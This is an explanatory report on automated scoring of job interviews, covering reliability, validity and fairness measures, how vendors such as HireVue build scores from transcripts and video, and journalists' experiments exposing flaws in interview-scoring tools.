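# Automated Scoring of Job Interviews and Written Answers: The Evidence on Validity and Fairness

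## What would show that a candidate's score is valid and fair?

Automated scoring of job interviews uses software to turn a candidate's answers into a number, a rank or a recommendation. The answers can be recorded interviews, spoken replies to a set scenario ("a customer is shouting at your colleague, what do you do?") or a few typed paragraphs. Many answers come from asynchronous video interviews, in which the candidate records replies to set questions with no interviewer present. Many employers buy the software from vendors such as HireVue, an American company, and use it early in hiring, when there are more applicants than recruiters have time to meet.

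Suppose a candidate for a call-centre job opens a link on her phone and records five two-minute answers. The software gives her 41 out of 100 for "teamwork", but the employer wants at least 50. She receives a rejection the next morning, before anybody at the company has watched her recordings.

To justify relying on a candidate's teamwork score, an employer would want to know that the candidate would have scored about the same on another day and that the score is related to teamwork. It would also want to know that people who score 41 tend to do the job worse than people who score 60, and that the score does not mark some groups down for reasons unrelated to the work. Each of these claims needs its own evidence. A vendor that calls its product "validated" may mean that its scores agree with human raters, that they predict job performance, or that men and women pass at similar rates, and any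 one of these can be true while the other two are false.

### Where the score falls in hiring

In *Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*, Hickman, Bosch and colleagues (2021) divide the content of a video interview into what candidates say, how they sound and what they do, such as smiling or looking away. Software measures some or all of this and combines it into a score for a personality trait or a competency (a named group of skills and behaviours, such as problem solving). Employers use these scores for early screening because they save time and money. Hickman and colleagues note that vendors often promise that the scores are reliable, free from bias and predictive of job performance.

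The newest products also ask the questions. SHRM, the US association for human-resources staff, reports in *The Rise of the AI Interviewers* (July 2026) that adoption has been strongest in frontline hiring, campus recruiting and early-career programmes, where one campaign can bring in thousands of applicants. Employers have begun to use these products for professional jobs too. When many people apply, a low score can be final. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied a vendor that scores online games rather than interviews. The average position there drew 2,404 applications, too many to review by hand, so the researchers treat a "do not recommend" from the software as a rejection.

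AI interviews are now common, but the available figures don't show how many candidates lose a job on an interview score alone. In Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* (2026), a survey of 2,950 active job seekers by a company that sells hiring software, 63% had sat an interview with an AI, up 13 percentage points in six months. WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026), a notice from an accountants' association, reports that 65% of hiring managers said AI rejects applicants before a human reviews them. But the poll behind it, MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), asked 1,000 US human-resources employees about AI in hiring generally, so software that filters résumés counts as well. Bommasani and colleagues report that over 60% of the Fortune 100 used HireVue's algorithms as of May 2023.

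### Reliability and the kinds of validity

The terms used to judge a score come from psychological testing. The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP) publishes guidelines on hiring tests, called the *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*. The American Psychological Association approved the current edition (2018) as one of its own official statements.

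Nearly all the evidence rests on correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures move together. At 1 they rise together in a perfect straight line, at 0 they have no straight-line relation, and at −1 one falls in a perfect straight line as the other rises. The values in between are easy to misread, but they can be translated into how often the higher scorer of two randomly chosen candidates is the better worker. If score and performance both follow a bell curve, this happens half the time at a correlation of 0, about 60% of the time at 0.3, and two-thirds of the time at 0.5.

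**Reliability** is how far a score stays the same across raters, occasions or repeated runs when the candidate has not changed. No candidate is perfectly consistent, as the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* points out, so every score carries some measurement error. A fixed program gives the same recording the same score every time, but a harder test is whether the candidate gets a similar score when she records again next week. She may have practised, be more nervous or tell a different story, all of which Hickman and colleagues list as reasons why interview scores often shift between occasions.

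An unreliable score cannot be valid. In classical test theory, a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If first and second attempts correlate at 0.49, the reliability is 0.49 and the maximum correlation is 0.7. The score can reach that maximum only if the outcome is measured without error, and outcomes usually contain some. If the outcome is supervisors' ratings that also have a reliability of 0.49, the maximum drops to √(0.49 × 0.49), or 0.49, even if the quality behind the score completely determines performance.

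**Construct validity** is how accurately a score represents the trait or concept it is named after, according to SIOP's plain-language summary of work by Hickman and colleagues. A quality such as teamwork can't be measured directly, so the evidence has to be indirect. Much of it is **convergent validity**, the correlation between a score and another measure of the same quality. For interview software, the other measure is usually ratings by trained people who watched the same answers, often using a rubric, a written scale that describes poor, middling and good answers. A careful investigator also checks that the score does not correlate strongly with things it should be separate from, which psychologists call **discriminant evidence**.

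**Criterion-related validity** is the correlation between a score and an outcome that matters, such as a supervisor's rating of job performance. The California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection* (2003) gives performance appraisals and peer reviews as typical outcomes, and lists two ways to run a study of this kind of validity.

In a predictive study, the employer scores applicants and measures their performance later, say after a year. In a concurrent study, the employer gives the interview to people who already hold the job and compares their scores with their current appraisals. A concurrent study takes weeks instead of a year, but employees differ from applicants. They have learned the work and have less at stake, and the worst performers may already have left. A predictive study matches the real situation better, but if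 the employer rejects the low scorers, nobody finds out how they would have done, and the correlation among the people hired shrinks. This is called range restriction. With normally distributed data, a true correlation of 0.5 across all applicants falls to about 0.33 when only the top-scoring half are hired. Researchers can correct for this statistically, but the correction depends on assumptions about the applicants who weren't hired.

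The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces federal law against job discrimination. Under its 1978 guidelines on selection methods, the EEOC (2024) accepts criterion-related and construct studies and also **content validity**, which is evidence that what a test asks for represents important parts of the job. A typing test for typists is an example. Content validity is easier to claim for interview questions than for interview scores. A question about an angry customer may well represent call-centre work, but the software may still score the answer on the length of the pauses.

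Under the guidelines, the evidence needed also depends on how the score is used. According to the EEOC, evidence good enough for a pass/fail screen may be too weak to justify ranking people by the same score. The cut-off of 50, which the candidate with 41 fell below, therefore needs its own justification. A modest correlation across the whole range does not show that people just below 50 do noticeably worse than people just above it.

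### One "teamwork" score, imagined in several ways

Suppose the formula behind the 41 only counts words. People who talk a lot on Monday mostly talk a lot on Friday too, so scores from the two days correlate at 0.85, and the vendor can truthfully advertise high reliability. But the score has no construct validity, because it measures talkativeness instead of teamwork. A quiet person whom everyone relies on would score 41, while a talkative person who avoids working with others would score 80. Comparing the scores with colleagues' ratings of teamwork would reveal the problem, and so would a suspiciously high correlation between the scores and talkativeness.

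Now suppose the vendor does better. It has trained people rate a thousand recordings for teamwork, builds software to reproduce their ratings, and finds that the software's scores correlate with the raters' at 0.7 on fresh recordings. This is real convergent evidence. But the raters saw only ten minutes of video, and perhaps they gave high marks to anyone who told a warm, fluent story about a group project. The software would then have learned to measure storytelling too, and a year later its scores might show no correlation with supervisors' ratings of how the new hires work with others. This is why Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of AI recruitment research, warn against automatically treating human agreement as ground truth.

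Human ratings sometimes predict performance, but software that agrees with those ratings may not. If the software's scores correlate at 0.7 with the raters' scores, and the raters' scores correlate at 0.3 with performance, the correlation between the software's scores and performance could be anywhere between about −0.47 and 0.89. It depends on which part of the raters' judgment the software has picked up, and the only way to find out is to measure performance.

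A score can also predict job performance without measuring the trait it is named for. Talkative people may well sell more by telephone. If they do, the word counter's score has criterion-related validity for hiring telephone salespeople, even though it doesn't measure teamwork. An employer might defend using it for that job. A hospital that bought the same "teamwork" score to choose nurses would be relying on its name, because evidence from telephone sales doesn't show that the score predicts how well nurses do their jobs.

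### Fair in which sense?

The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the main American code for test makers, treats fairness as a basic property of a test. The 2014 edition, issued by the American Educational Research Association and two partner organizations, gathered the topic into a single chapter and placed it among the foundations, beside validity and reliability. But people mean different things by a fair score, and a tool can satisfy one meaning while failing another.

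The easiest meaning of fairness to check is **equal selection rates**. Suppose 100 men and 100 women record answers, and 50 of the men and 40 of the women advance, giving selection rates of 50% and 40%. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most selected group, so for women it is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in the US EEOC guidelines, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of adverse impact, meaning a substantially lower selection rate for one group than for another, whatever the intention. With 40 women advancing, the ratio does not trigger the rule, but with 39 it would. New York City's Local Law 144 requires yearly bias audits that use the same ratio. The rule's federal standing is in doubt because the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) has called the guidelines' reading of the law unconstitutional, and Law360's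 *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind them has gone to the White House.

A single rejected woman should not decide whether a tool is discriminatory, and the guidelines allow for that. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if the numbers are small and the gap could be luck. A ratio above 0.8 may count if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms. Bommasani and colleagues use a standard test for the luck part. Take the difference between the two selection rates and divide it by the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce:

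z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, the difference in selection rates is statistically significant if z is at least 1.96 or at most −1.96.

| Men who advance | Women who advance | Impact ratio | z |
|---|---|---|---|
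| 50 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.80 | 1.42 |
| 50 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 0.78 | 1.57 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 400 of 1,000 | 0.80 | 4.49 |
| 500 of 1,000 | 420 of 1,000 | 0.84 | 3.59 |

With 100 applicants in each group, a selection-rate ratio of 0.78 falls below the four-fifths threshold but could still be due to chance. A ratio of 0.84 is above the threshold, yet chance is a very poor explanation for it when each group has 1,000 applicants.

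A useless score can still have a good impact ratio. If a random number generator replaced the software, every candidate would get a number between 0 and 100 that had nothing to do with their answers. If the top half advanced, men and women would pass at about the same rate, so the impact ratio would be close to 1, and an employer could truthfully report that the tool had passed a four-fifths test. (In a pool of 100 men and 100 women, luck alone would push one group's ratio below 0.8 about one time in eight. With 1,000 of each, this would almost never happen.) Yet the score would predict nothing, and it would have no reliability, since a second attempt would produce an unrelated number.

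**Equal accuracy of measurement** is a separate requirement. Candidates who are equally good at teamwork should get the same score on average, whatever group they belong to, and the errors around that average should be equally large. Software that scores transcripts might fail this requirement if it transcribes one regional accent poorly. Speakers with that accent might average 52 where equally able candidates average 60. Or their average might be right but their individual scores much noisier, so that more good candidates fail and more weak ones pass. In the noisy case, the two groups could pass at nearly identical rates, and an audit of impact ratios would miss the problem. Detecting it requires another measure of teamwork for both groups. If that measure is human ratings, and the raters also mark the accent down, the comparison will make the software look accurate.

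**Equal prediction** means that the same score predicts the same job performance in every group. Suppose supervisors give women who scored 60 an average rating of 3.9 out of 5, and men who scored 60 an average of 3.5. The score then underrates women. If an employer requires a 60 from everyone, it will reject women just below 60 who would have done better than some of the men just above it. Checking for equal prediction requires performance records for enough people in each group, which few employers have, and supervisors who rate both groups evenly. If supervisors also underrate women, a score with the same bias will appear to predict equally well for everyone.

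The random score does well by these standards of fairness. It is equally inaccurate for everyone, and if men and women perform equally well on average, it also predicts performance equally well for both, because it has no predictive value for either. Showing that a score is fair in any of these senses therefore doesn't show that it is valid.

An accurate score can also produce unequal selection rates. Suppose that in one pool of applicants, 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women would do the job well, perhaps because more of the men had done similar work before. A flawless score would select exactly those people, and its impact ratio would be 0.75, compared with about 1 for the random number generator. Because 0.75 is below four-fifths, the guidelines would require the employer to produce its validity evidence.

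## How does software turn an answer into a score?

The faults a score has depend largely on how its makers built it, so it helps to follow one answer through the software. Suppose the call-centre candidate, describing a time she worked with other people, says this:

"It was a hard shift, but my team and I calmed an angry customer."

### From recording to text

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, by Liff, Mondragon and colleagues (HireVue staff and a university co-author), describes a typical set-up. Candidates usually answered five or six questions. They had three minutes for each and spoke for about a minute and three-quarters. Speech-recognition software then transcribed the recording.

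Engineers judge a transcript by its word error rate, the number of words replaced, dropped or added by mistake, divided by the number of words spoken. One wrong word in a 14-word sentence is an error rate of 7%, but it can change the meaning, as when the software hears "called an angry customer" instead of "calmed an angry customer". HireVue's *2025 Explainability Statement* gives an average rate below 10% for English in the United States. Amazon's researchers measured 15% in a test where recent hires recorded spoken replies to workplace scenarios (Liu, McNeney and colleagues, *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*).

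According to an undated HireVue help page, an audio problem in any one answer leaves the whole interview unscored. The listed causes include background noise, too few words and a "very strong accent". The employer then has to review the interview by hand or ask the candidate to record again.

### From text to numbers

A scoring model works on numbers, and developers have had four main ways of getting them from a transcript.

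The oldest method is to count words. The sample sentence becomes a long row of zeros with a 1 for each word it contains, such as "hard", "shift" and "team". The row doesn't record word order, so "my team calmed an angry customer" and "an angry customer calmed my team" produce the same row.

Dictionaries sort words into categories such as positive and negative emotion. In a simple sentiment dictionary, "hard" and "angry" might each count −1 and "calmed" +1, which makes the sentence slightly negative even though the angry person is the customer. Liff and colleagues say sentiment analysis suits interviews poorly, partly because it may not distinguish an unhappy customer from an unhappy applicant.

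Contextual language models such as Google's BERT and RoBERTa, Facebook's later version of it, represent each word as a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. The numbers for "hard" in "a hard shift" are close to those for "difficult", while in "a hard surface" they are closer to those for "solid". HireVue's version, which the company has adjusted using interview transcripts, turns an answer into 768 numbers, none of which stands for teamwork or anything else a person could name.

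The newest method is to give a large language model the transcript and a rubric and ask for a rating. For the sample sentence, it might return 2 out of 5 and explain that the candidate reports what the team achieved but not what she did herself. This method doesn't require collecting thousands of rated answers first, but that doesn't mean its ratings can be trusted. In a guide for employers, HireVue says it uses generative models to write summaries and run its AI Interviewer, but still uses RoBERTa for its AI-scored interviews.

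The newer method is not always more accurate. In *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data* (2023), Rottman, Gardner and colleagues, all at HireVue, tried to predict the performance ratings of newly hired teachers from their interviews. Predictions based only on which words each person used had a correlation of 0.547 with the ratings, compared with 0.513 for predictions based on RoBERTa's numbers and 0.556 for predictions based on both.

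### Voices and faces

Earlier systems also measured how candidates sounded and looked. *Digital Video and Game Based Assessments* (Leutner and Aichholzer, 2020) describes a HireVue system with more than 6,000 measurements per interview, including changes in tone, the length of gaps between words, and over 250 variables for facial movements such as a raised brow or a wrinkled nose. Hickman and colleagues used free software to measure similar features, including pitch, loudness and head angle.

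Adding audio and video to one HireVue model barely improved its accuracy. Words alone gave a correlation of 0.5632 with the target, and audio and video raised it to 0.5644. Yet EPIC's *In re HireVue*, a page from a US privacy group, cites the company as saying that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. Both figures can be right, because if people who give warm answers also tend to smile, a model can shift some of the weight from the words to the smile without becoming more accurate. A candidate who gives an equally warm answer without smiling then loses points for no good reason. HireVue has since stopped analysing faces, as SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening* reports, and its current interview scores use only the transcript.

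### From many numbers to one

HireVue's final step is a regression, which multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. In a simplified example, the regression might start everyone at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 5, add 0.4 for "team" and 0.3 for "calmed", and subtract 0.1 for "angry". The sample sentence would score 3.1.

An algorithm finds the weights that best reproduce a **target**, such as human ratings, across thousands of earlier answers. It can also fit coincidences in those answers. If the only two people who said "spreadsheet" happened to have high ratings, the closest fit would give a higher score to everyone who says the word. Rottman and colleagues had 16,285 measurements per person and performance ratings for only 13,518 people, which made such coincidences easy to fit. They used ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, so a word gets a large weight only when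 there is strong evidence for it. Developers then check the model on answers they held back from training.

### What is the model trained to reproduce?

The choice of target matters more than any other design decision because it determines what the score means. Two vendors could use the same transcripts and algorithm and both call the result "teamwork", yet measure different things because they chose different targets.

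Most published interview systems are trained to predict **human ratings of the answer**, so a candidate's score estimates the rating that trained raters would have given. If the raters favoured polished storytellers, the model will score them higher too. Restricting the model to text doesn't fully prevent this. Amazon's raters listened to recordings, while the model received only transcripts. Liu and colleagues chose text so that the model could not pick up accent or pitch directly. But if raters gave lower scores to speakers with a certain accent, and those speakers tended to use certain phrases, the model could learn to give lower scores to answers with those phrases.

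A developer can instead train the model on **candidates' own personality questionnaires**. The score then estimates how a candidate would describe herself. Hickman and colleagues, who trained models on both kinds of target, note that people know their own thoughts and feelings better than any interviewer does. But people also flatter themselves, and applicants have a reason to fake their answers. The traits they report may not show in an interview, and the study found little evidence that the models trained on self-reports were reliable or valid.

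**Job performance** is an obvious choice of outcome to predict because employers care about it. Leutner and Aichholzer describe custom HireVue models that predict performance, sales or length of employment. They say this works best when many employees do the same job and the employer rates them all on a consistent scale. The score then estimates future sales or a supervisor's future opinion, including any luck or prejudice behind it. Rottman and colleagues point out that if supervisors rate one sex lower than the other, a phrase such as "my husband" can help the model predict ratings merely because it reveals the speaker's probable sex. In their own data, Black teachers' performance ratings averaged 0.44 standard deviations below those of White teachers, and the first model trained on those ratings produced a gap of 0.62. Performance data also exist only for people who were hired.

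Liu and colleagues also had performance ratings but used them only to check the finished scores. They argue that a model trained on named skills is easier to explain, more clearly related to the job and easier to defend in court than a "black box" trained on performance.

The last option is **resemblance to current employees**. HireVue's help page describes its assessment as a comparison with "top performers for the same position", but then says that the input for the interview models was trained analysts' ratings. An employer should ask which of the two it is buying. Leutner and Aichholzer list past recruitment decisions among the possible targets, and a model trained on those would estimate how much a candidate sounds like the people the company's recruiters have chosen before. If the recruiters have always preferred confident talkers, the model will give confident talkers higher scores.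 If the training data contain only successful employees, the model also cannot distinguish the habits that make them good at the job from habits that everybody at the company shares.

### How raters produce a target

Human ratings are only useful as a target if the raters roughly agree. Liff and colleagues hired 30 raters and gave them an introductory session of up to two hours, plus a session of 60 to 90 minutes for each competency. The raters practised on real answers, compared their ratings and discussed the differences. They used a five-point rubric with examples of behaviour, and rated one competency at a time to keep the task manageable. The answers for each competency came from a separate set of interviews, so that a candidate's good answer about teamwork would not influence the rating of her problem solving. At least two people, including one man and one woman, rated each answer,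 and the model's target was the average of their ratings.

Averaging helps because one rater's harshness partly cancels another's generosity. If single ratings have reliability r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Amazon's 40 raters had graduate training in workplace psychology and spent four weeks on calibration, yet the reliability of a single rater was only 0.21 to 0.29. Liu and colleagues report 0.91 to 0.94 for averaged ratings, which matches what the Spearman-Brown formula gives for an average of 40 raters. But only five or six people rated each candidate in the data they used, and for that many raters the formula gives about 0.57 to 0.71. That range includes the average of 0.66 that Liff and colleagues report for two or three raters per answer. In both projects, a different set of trained raters would have produced a noticeably different target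 for the software to predict.

According to HireVue's statement, the company also re-scored or removed answers on which raters differed widely. This gives the model more consistent scores to learn from, but live candidates also give answers that experts would disagree about, and the software scores those without indicating any uncertainty. If the company also removed disputed answers from its test data, its reported agreement with human raters will be higher than it would be for ordinary candidates.

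### Adding a penalty for group differences

Developers can also train a model to produce smaller gaps between groups. One goal is **demographic parity**, which requires equal selection rates. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (2018) describes it as a stronger version of the four-fifths rule. Amazon's team used a "demographic parity loss", based on Agarwal, Dudík and Wu's *Fair Regression* (2019). A loss is the quantity that training tries to minimise.

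HireVue's method is a simpler relative. Rottman and colleagues minimise

total cost = prediction error + α × (size of the weights) + β × (group gap)

where the group gap is the sum, over all groups, of (the group's average score − the overall average score)². The developers choose α and β. Suppose equal numbers of men and women average 3.2 and 3.0, so the overall average is 3.1. The group gap is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. If β is zero, the algorithm ignores it. As β rises, the algorithm accepts more prediction error in exchange for a smaller gap. This brings the groups' averages together, whereas full demographic parity would require the same share of each group above every possible cut-off.

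For the teachers, the trade-off looked like this:

| β | Correlation with performance ratings | Black–White gap in scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.556 | −0.617 |
| 0.3 | 0.543 | −0.412 |
| 30 | 0.484 | −0.053 |
| 100 | 0.482 | −0.046 |

Most of the gap disappears, while the correlation with supervisors' ratings falls modestly. If those ratings were partly prejudiced, a model whose scores match them less closely could be measuring teaching better, but these data can't show whether that happened.

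The algorithm needs data on people's groups during training, but not when it scores a new candidate. HireVue's software estimated the teachers' groups from their names and a still image from the video. US law prohibits adjusting an applicant's score because of her race or sex, so the penalty can only change the weight given to what people say. It shifts weight towards phrases that the lower-scoring group uses more often and away from phrases that group uses less often.

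That indirect route is the basis of a serious objection. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* that fairness constraints on flexible, nonlinear models almost always make the same score predict different performance in different groups. The minority candidates who lose out tend to be those whose answers resemble the majority's, and they may be among the best qualified. HireVue's last step is linear, so the proof doesn't directly apply, but there too a Black applicant who speaks like the average White applicant would gain little from the shifted weights.

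Speer, Hickman and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection*, tested HireVue's type of penalty in simulations and six real assessments. Scores with the penalty generally predicted about as well as traditional scores, with less risk of adverse impact. This is good evidence that the penalty need not make a test much less predictive, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a score can predict well overall and still underrate some members of one group.

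### From a score to a rejection

Another undated help page from HireVue explains how the software turns the model's output into a percentile. Each competency gets a score from 1 to 5, usually based on a single question. The software adds these scores and converts the total into a percentile among everyone who applied for the same job. A percentile of 41 would mean that the candidate scored higher than 41% of the other applicants. The same recordings might have put her at 70 if the other applicants had been weaker.

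By default, the system colours the bottom third of applicants red, the middle third yellow and the top third green, so a third are marked red however good they are. A product summary from HireVue (2025) likewise describes candidates appearing in tiers and in rank order, to support "human decision-making".

The employer decides what happens to candidates in the red band. HireVue's guide says that employers set all thresholds, tier labels and pass/fail criteria, and the company's explainability statement says the final decision always remains with them. In practice, that decision can be a rule that someone set up months earlier. The help page on colour bands says most customers review the videos, but also that customers often use "automated actions" to advance or reject candidates based on their scores.

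The choice of cut-off also affects fairness, even if the model stays the same. According to HireVue's statement, small group differences in scores are likely to yield "highly similar passing rates", but that depends on how strict the employer is. Suppose two groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width, with averages 0.2 standard deviations apart. If the cut-off passes half of the higher-scoring group, it passes 42% of the other, an impact ratio of 0.84. If it passes 10% of the higher-scoring group, it passes 6.9% of the other, and the ratio falls to 0.69. A vendor could truthfully report that its model passed the four-fifths test at the first cut-off, and an employer using the second could still fail it.

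## Why did scoring candidates' faces become a scandal?

Until 2020, HireVue's software scored candidates partly on how their faces moved. Candidates could not see their scores, and critics doubted that a face could show whether somebody would be good at a job. HireVue's own figures later suggested that facial movements had added almost nothing to the accuracy of the scores.

### What HireVue said it drew from a face

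HireVue based its facial measurements on the Facial Action Coding System, which psychologists developed in the 1970s to describe expressions by the movements that make them up. Leutner and Aichholzer report that the software looked for 64 such movements, including tilts of the head. The coding system describes only the movement, such as a wrinkled nose, so HireVue's model had to estimate what that movement implied about a candidate's team orientation or willingness to learn.

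HireVue made bolder claims in its marketing. According to EPIC, the company said that it collected "tens of thousands of data points" from each interview, including a candidate's "intonation" and "emotions", and that its assessments would reveal "emotional intelligence" and "social aptitudes".

HireVue attributed 10% to 30% of a candidate's score to facial expressions, which was enough to decide an application. Suppose two candidates give the same answers and both earn 60 out of 100 for their words, but one earns 80 for facial expressions and the other earns 20. If facial expressions count for 20% of the total, the candidates' totals are 64 and 52. An employer that requires 60 would advance only the first candidate.

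### The complaint to the Federal Trade Commission

On 6 November 2019, EPIC asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, to investigate HireVue. Its *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) accused the company of deceptive and unfair practices.

The deception charge depended on how "facial recognition" is defined. HireVue told candidates that it did not use facial recognition technology or track facial features "for identity recognition purposes". EPIC called this false because the FTC's definition of facial recognition includes software that merely detects the geometry of a face. But HireVue's statement can also be read more narrowly, as a denial that the software identified people.

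The unfairness charge was about the scores themselves. Under US law, a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. EPIC argued that candidates were losing job opportunities because of secret algorithms they could neither opt out of nor challenge. It also said HireVue had not ensured that its scores were accurate, reliable or valid, which is a complaint about missing proof and doesn't show that the scores were wrong.

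EPIC's figure of 700 companies relying on HireVue's assessments probably overstates how many used automated scores. HireVue's chief executive, Kevin Parker, said that only about 20% of customers used the scoring feature, which would be roughly 140 employers (Kahn, 2021, *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*). At the others, people reviewed the videos.

HireVue said it had done nothing illegal. EPIC's page on the case lists no action by the FTC, which does not have to act on such requests.

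### HireVue drops facial analysis

On 12 January 2021, HireVue (2021) announced that it had removed visual analysis from all its new assessments in early 2020. SHRM dates the change to March 2020. HireVue published the results of an outside audit in the same press release, and some later accounts treat the audit as the cause. For example, Drage and Mackereth (2022) write in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* that the change followed the audit. HireVue says it made the change independently.

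HireVue's stated reason was that software had become much better at analysing language, so visual analysis "no longer significantly added value". Lindsey Zuloaga, its chief data scientist, told Kahn that non-verbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Parker also said that such a small gain wasn't worth having when people were so worried about bias. EPIC (2021) likewise pointed out that the announcement came a year after its complaint and that HireVue had acknowledged the public outcry.

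Advances in language software can't be the whole explanation. The model that Leutner and Aichholzer describe relied on word counts and dictionaries, and adding audio and video barely improved it. If scores and target follow bell curves, the improved model ranks about one more pair of candidates correctly out of every 2,000. In this model, at least, faces added almost nothing even before newer language models replaced word counts.

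Wired's *Job Screening Service Halts Facial Analysis of Applicants* (2021) reported that HireVue was still analysing applicants' intonation after it had stopped analysing their faces.

### Can software read a person from a face?

The main scientific objection came from *Emotional expressions reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of the evidence for the common belief that facial movements reveal what a person feels. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But how they express an emotion varies a great deal between cultures, situations and individuals, and similar movements can express different emotions. A candidate who scowls at the camera may be angry, or she may be thinking about a hard question.

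*Emotion-Detection Applications Built on Outdated Science, Report Warns* (Association for Psychological Science, 2019) reports the review's warning that software used in job interviews may detect applicants' facial movements but does not detect what those movements mean psychologically. Barrett's later research, described in Northeastern University's *You can’t determine emotion from someone’s facial movements*, found that well-known actors used many different facial movements to portray the same emotion, and that similar poses did not reliably express the same emotion.

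Inferring a personality trait from a face requires a further step. Even if software correctly detected that a candidate was nervous, she might only be nervous about being filmed. Her face would not show how she would cope with angry customers after six months in the job.

Vendors can reasonably reply that their models only need to find patterns that correlate with an outcome, such as expert ratings or sales, and don't need to read emotions. If people who raise their eyebrows more also sell more, a model can use eyebrow movement to predict sales even if no one knows what the movement means. The research on emotions doesn't rule this out.

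Whether the reply succeeds depends on which outcome is being predicted. When the outcome is human ratings, a link with smiling may only show that raters like people who smile. Leutner and Aichholzer cite Nguyen, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2014), who found that automatically measured behaviour in interviews explained 36% of the variation in hiring decisions. This is good evidence that such behaviour is related to interviewers' choices, but it doesn't show that the interviewers chose well. Leutner and Aichholzer also warn that studies of personality based on observers' ratings may pick up reactions to age, attractiveness or gender.

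Job performance is a better outcome for testing the reply. But HireVue's published correlations with outcomes such as sales were for whole models, so they don't show that faces contributed anything. To defend facial analysis, a vendor would have to score the same candidates with and without it and show that including it improves predictions of their later performance. Zuloaga's figures are the closest to such a comparison, and they support leaving faces out. The best case for including faces is in customer service, where looking friendly may be part of the job, but even there they contributed only 4%.

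A model that uses any useful pattern can also pick up ones that have nothing to do with the candidate. In 2021, two teams of journalists tested for this.

### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

Retorio, a start-up in Munich, sold software that produced a personality profile from a candidate's voice, language, gestures and facial expressions. The profile used the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and other negative emotions). Journalists at Bavaria's public broadcaster wanted to know whether irrelevant details would change a candidate's profile.

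Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) explains how they made several hundred clips, changing one factor at a time. In one set, an actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, with the same words and manner each time. In the other, video producers took recordings of a diverse group of people and altered them digitally. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports these results:

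| Change | Person | Effect on the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | White actress | Less conscientious |
| Headscarf | White actress | Much less neurotic |
| Darker picture | Black woman | Less agreeable, more neurotic |
| Bookshelf or art in the background | Asian man | Much more conscientious, significantly less neurotic |

The bookshelf test is the most convincing of these. An actress can't repeat a performance exactly, so a small change in her manner might explain part of the effect of the glasses. In the bookshelf test, the background was changed digitally, so the man's face, voice and words stayed the same. His conscientiousness can't have changed either, so the score must have been measuring something else.

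Changes to the audio had little effect, which suggests that Retorio's profile depended heavily on the picture. HireVue's scores depended mostly on words. The experiment is strong evidence against Retorio's product as of early 2021, but other vendors' software might have behaved differently.

Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. That is probably true, since human interviewers notice glasses and bookshelves too, but vendors promise that this kind of software will be more objective than they are. Retorio's co-founder, Christoph Hohenberger, later said he did not know the details of the journalists' methods. He described the software as an assistant that people use alongside their own judgment, "not an automatic filter". But a human reviewer can correct for the bookshelf only if she knows that it affected the score.

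### An English test passed in German

In the second experiment, journalists tested what happens when an answer makes no sense. For MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found*, they advertised a fake job for an office administrator and researcher on two products, MyInterview and Curious Thing. One of the journalists, Hilke Schellmann, then applied.

Curious Thing interviewed her by phone. After an ordinary interview in English, it gave her 8.5 out of 9 for English competency. She then took the interview again, answering every question by reading aloud from the German Wikipedia entry on psychometrics, and the software gave her 6 out of 9. She repeated the German interview and got another 6. The two scores were consistent, but they could not have measured her English because she had spoken only German.

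Schellmann read the same German text on MyInterview, which uses video. The software transcribed her German as English nonsense, including the phrase "So humidity is desk a beat-up," and rated her a 73% match for the job. That score put her in the top half of the people the journalists had asked to apply.

Curious Thing's co-founder, Han Xu, said that nobody had tested the system in German before and called the result "an extremely valuable data point". Clayton Donnelly, a psychologist working with MyInterview, said that the algorithm had taken her personality traits from her voice instead of her words. That explanation makes the product look worse, because it means that a candidate can score well without saying anything intelligible. Fred Oswald, a professor of organizational psychology at Rice University, told the magazine that intonation was not a reliable or valid basis for hiring.

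This experiment was much smaller than the Bavarian one, with one candidate and a handful of interviews. It shows that neither product reliably detected an answer it couldn't interpret. A candidate with poor audio or an unfamiliar accent could also produce a garbled transcript, and the employer might see only a normal-looking score. The experiment can't show how often ordinary candidates get a wrong score, because hardly any of them would answer an English interview in German.

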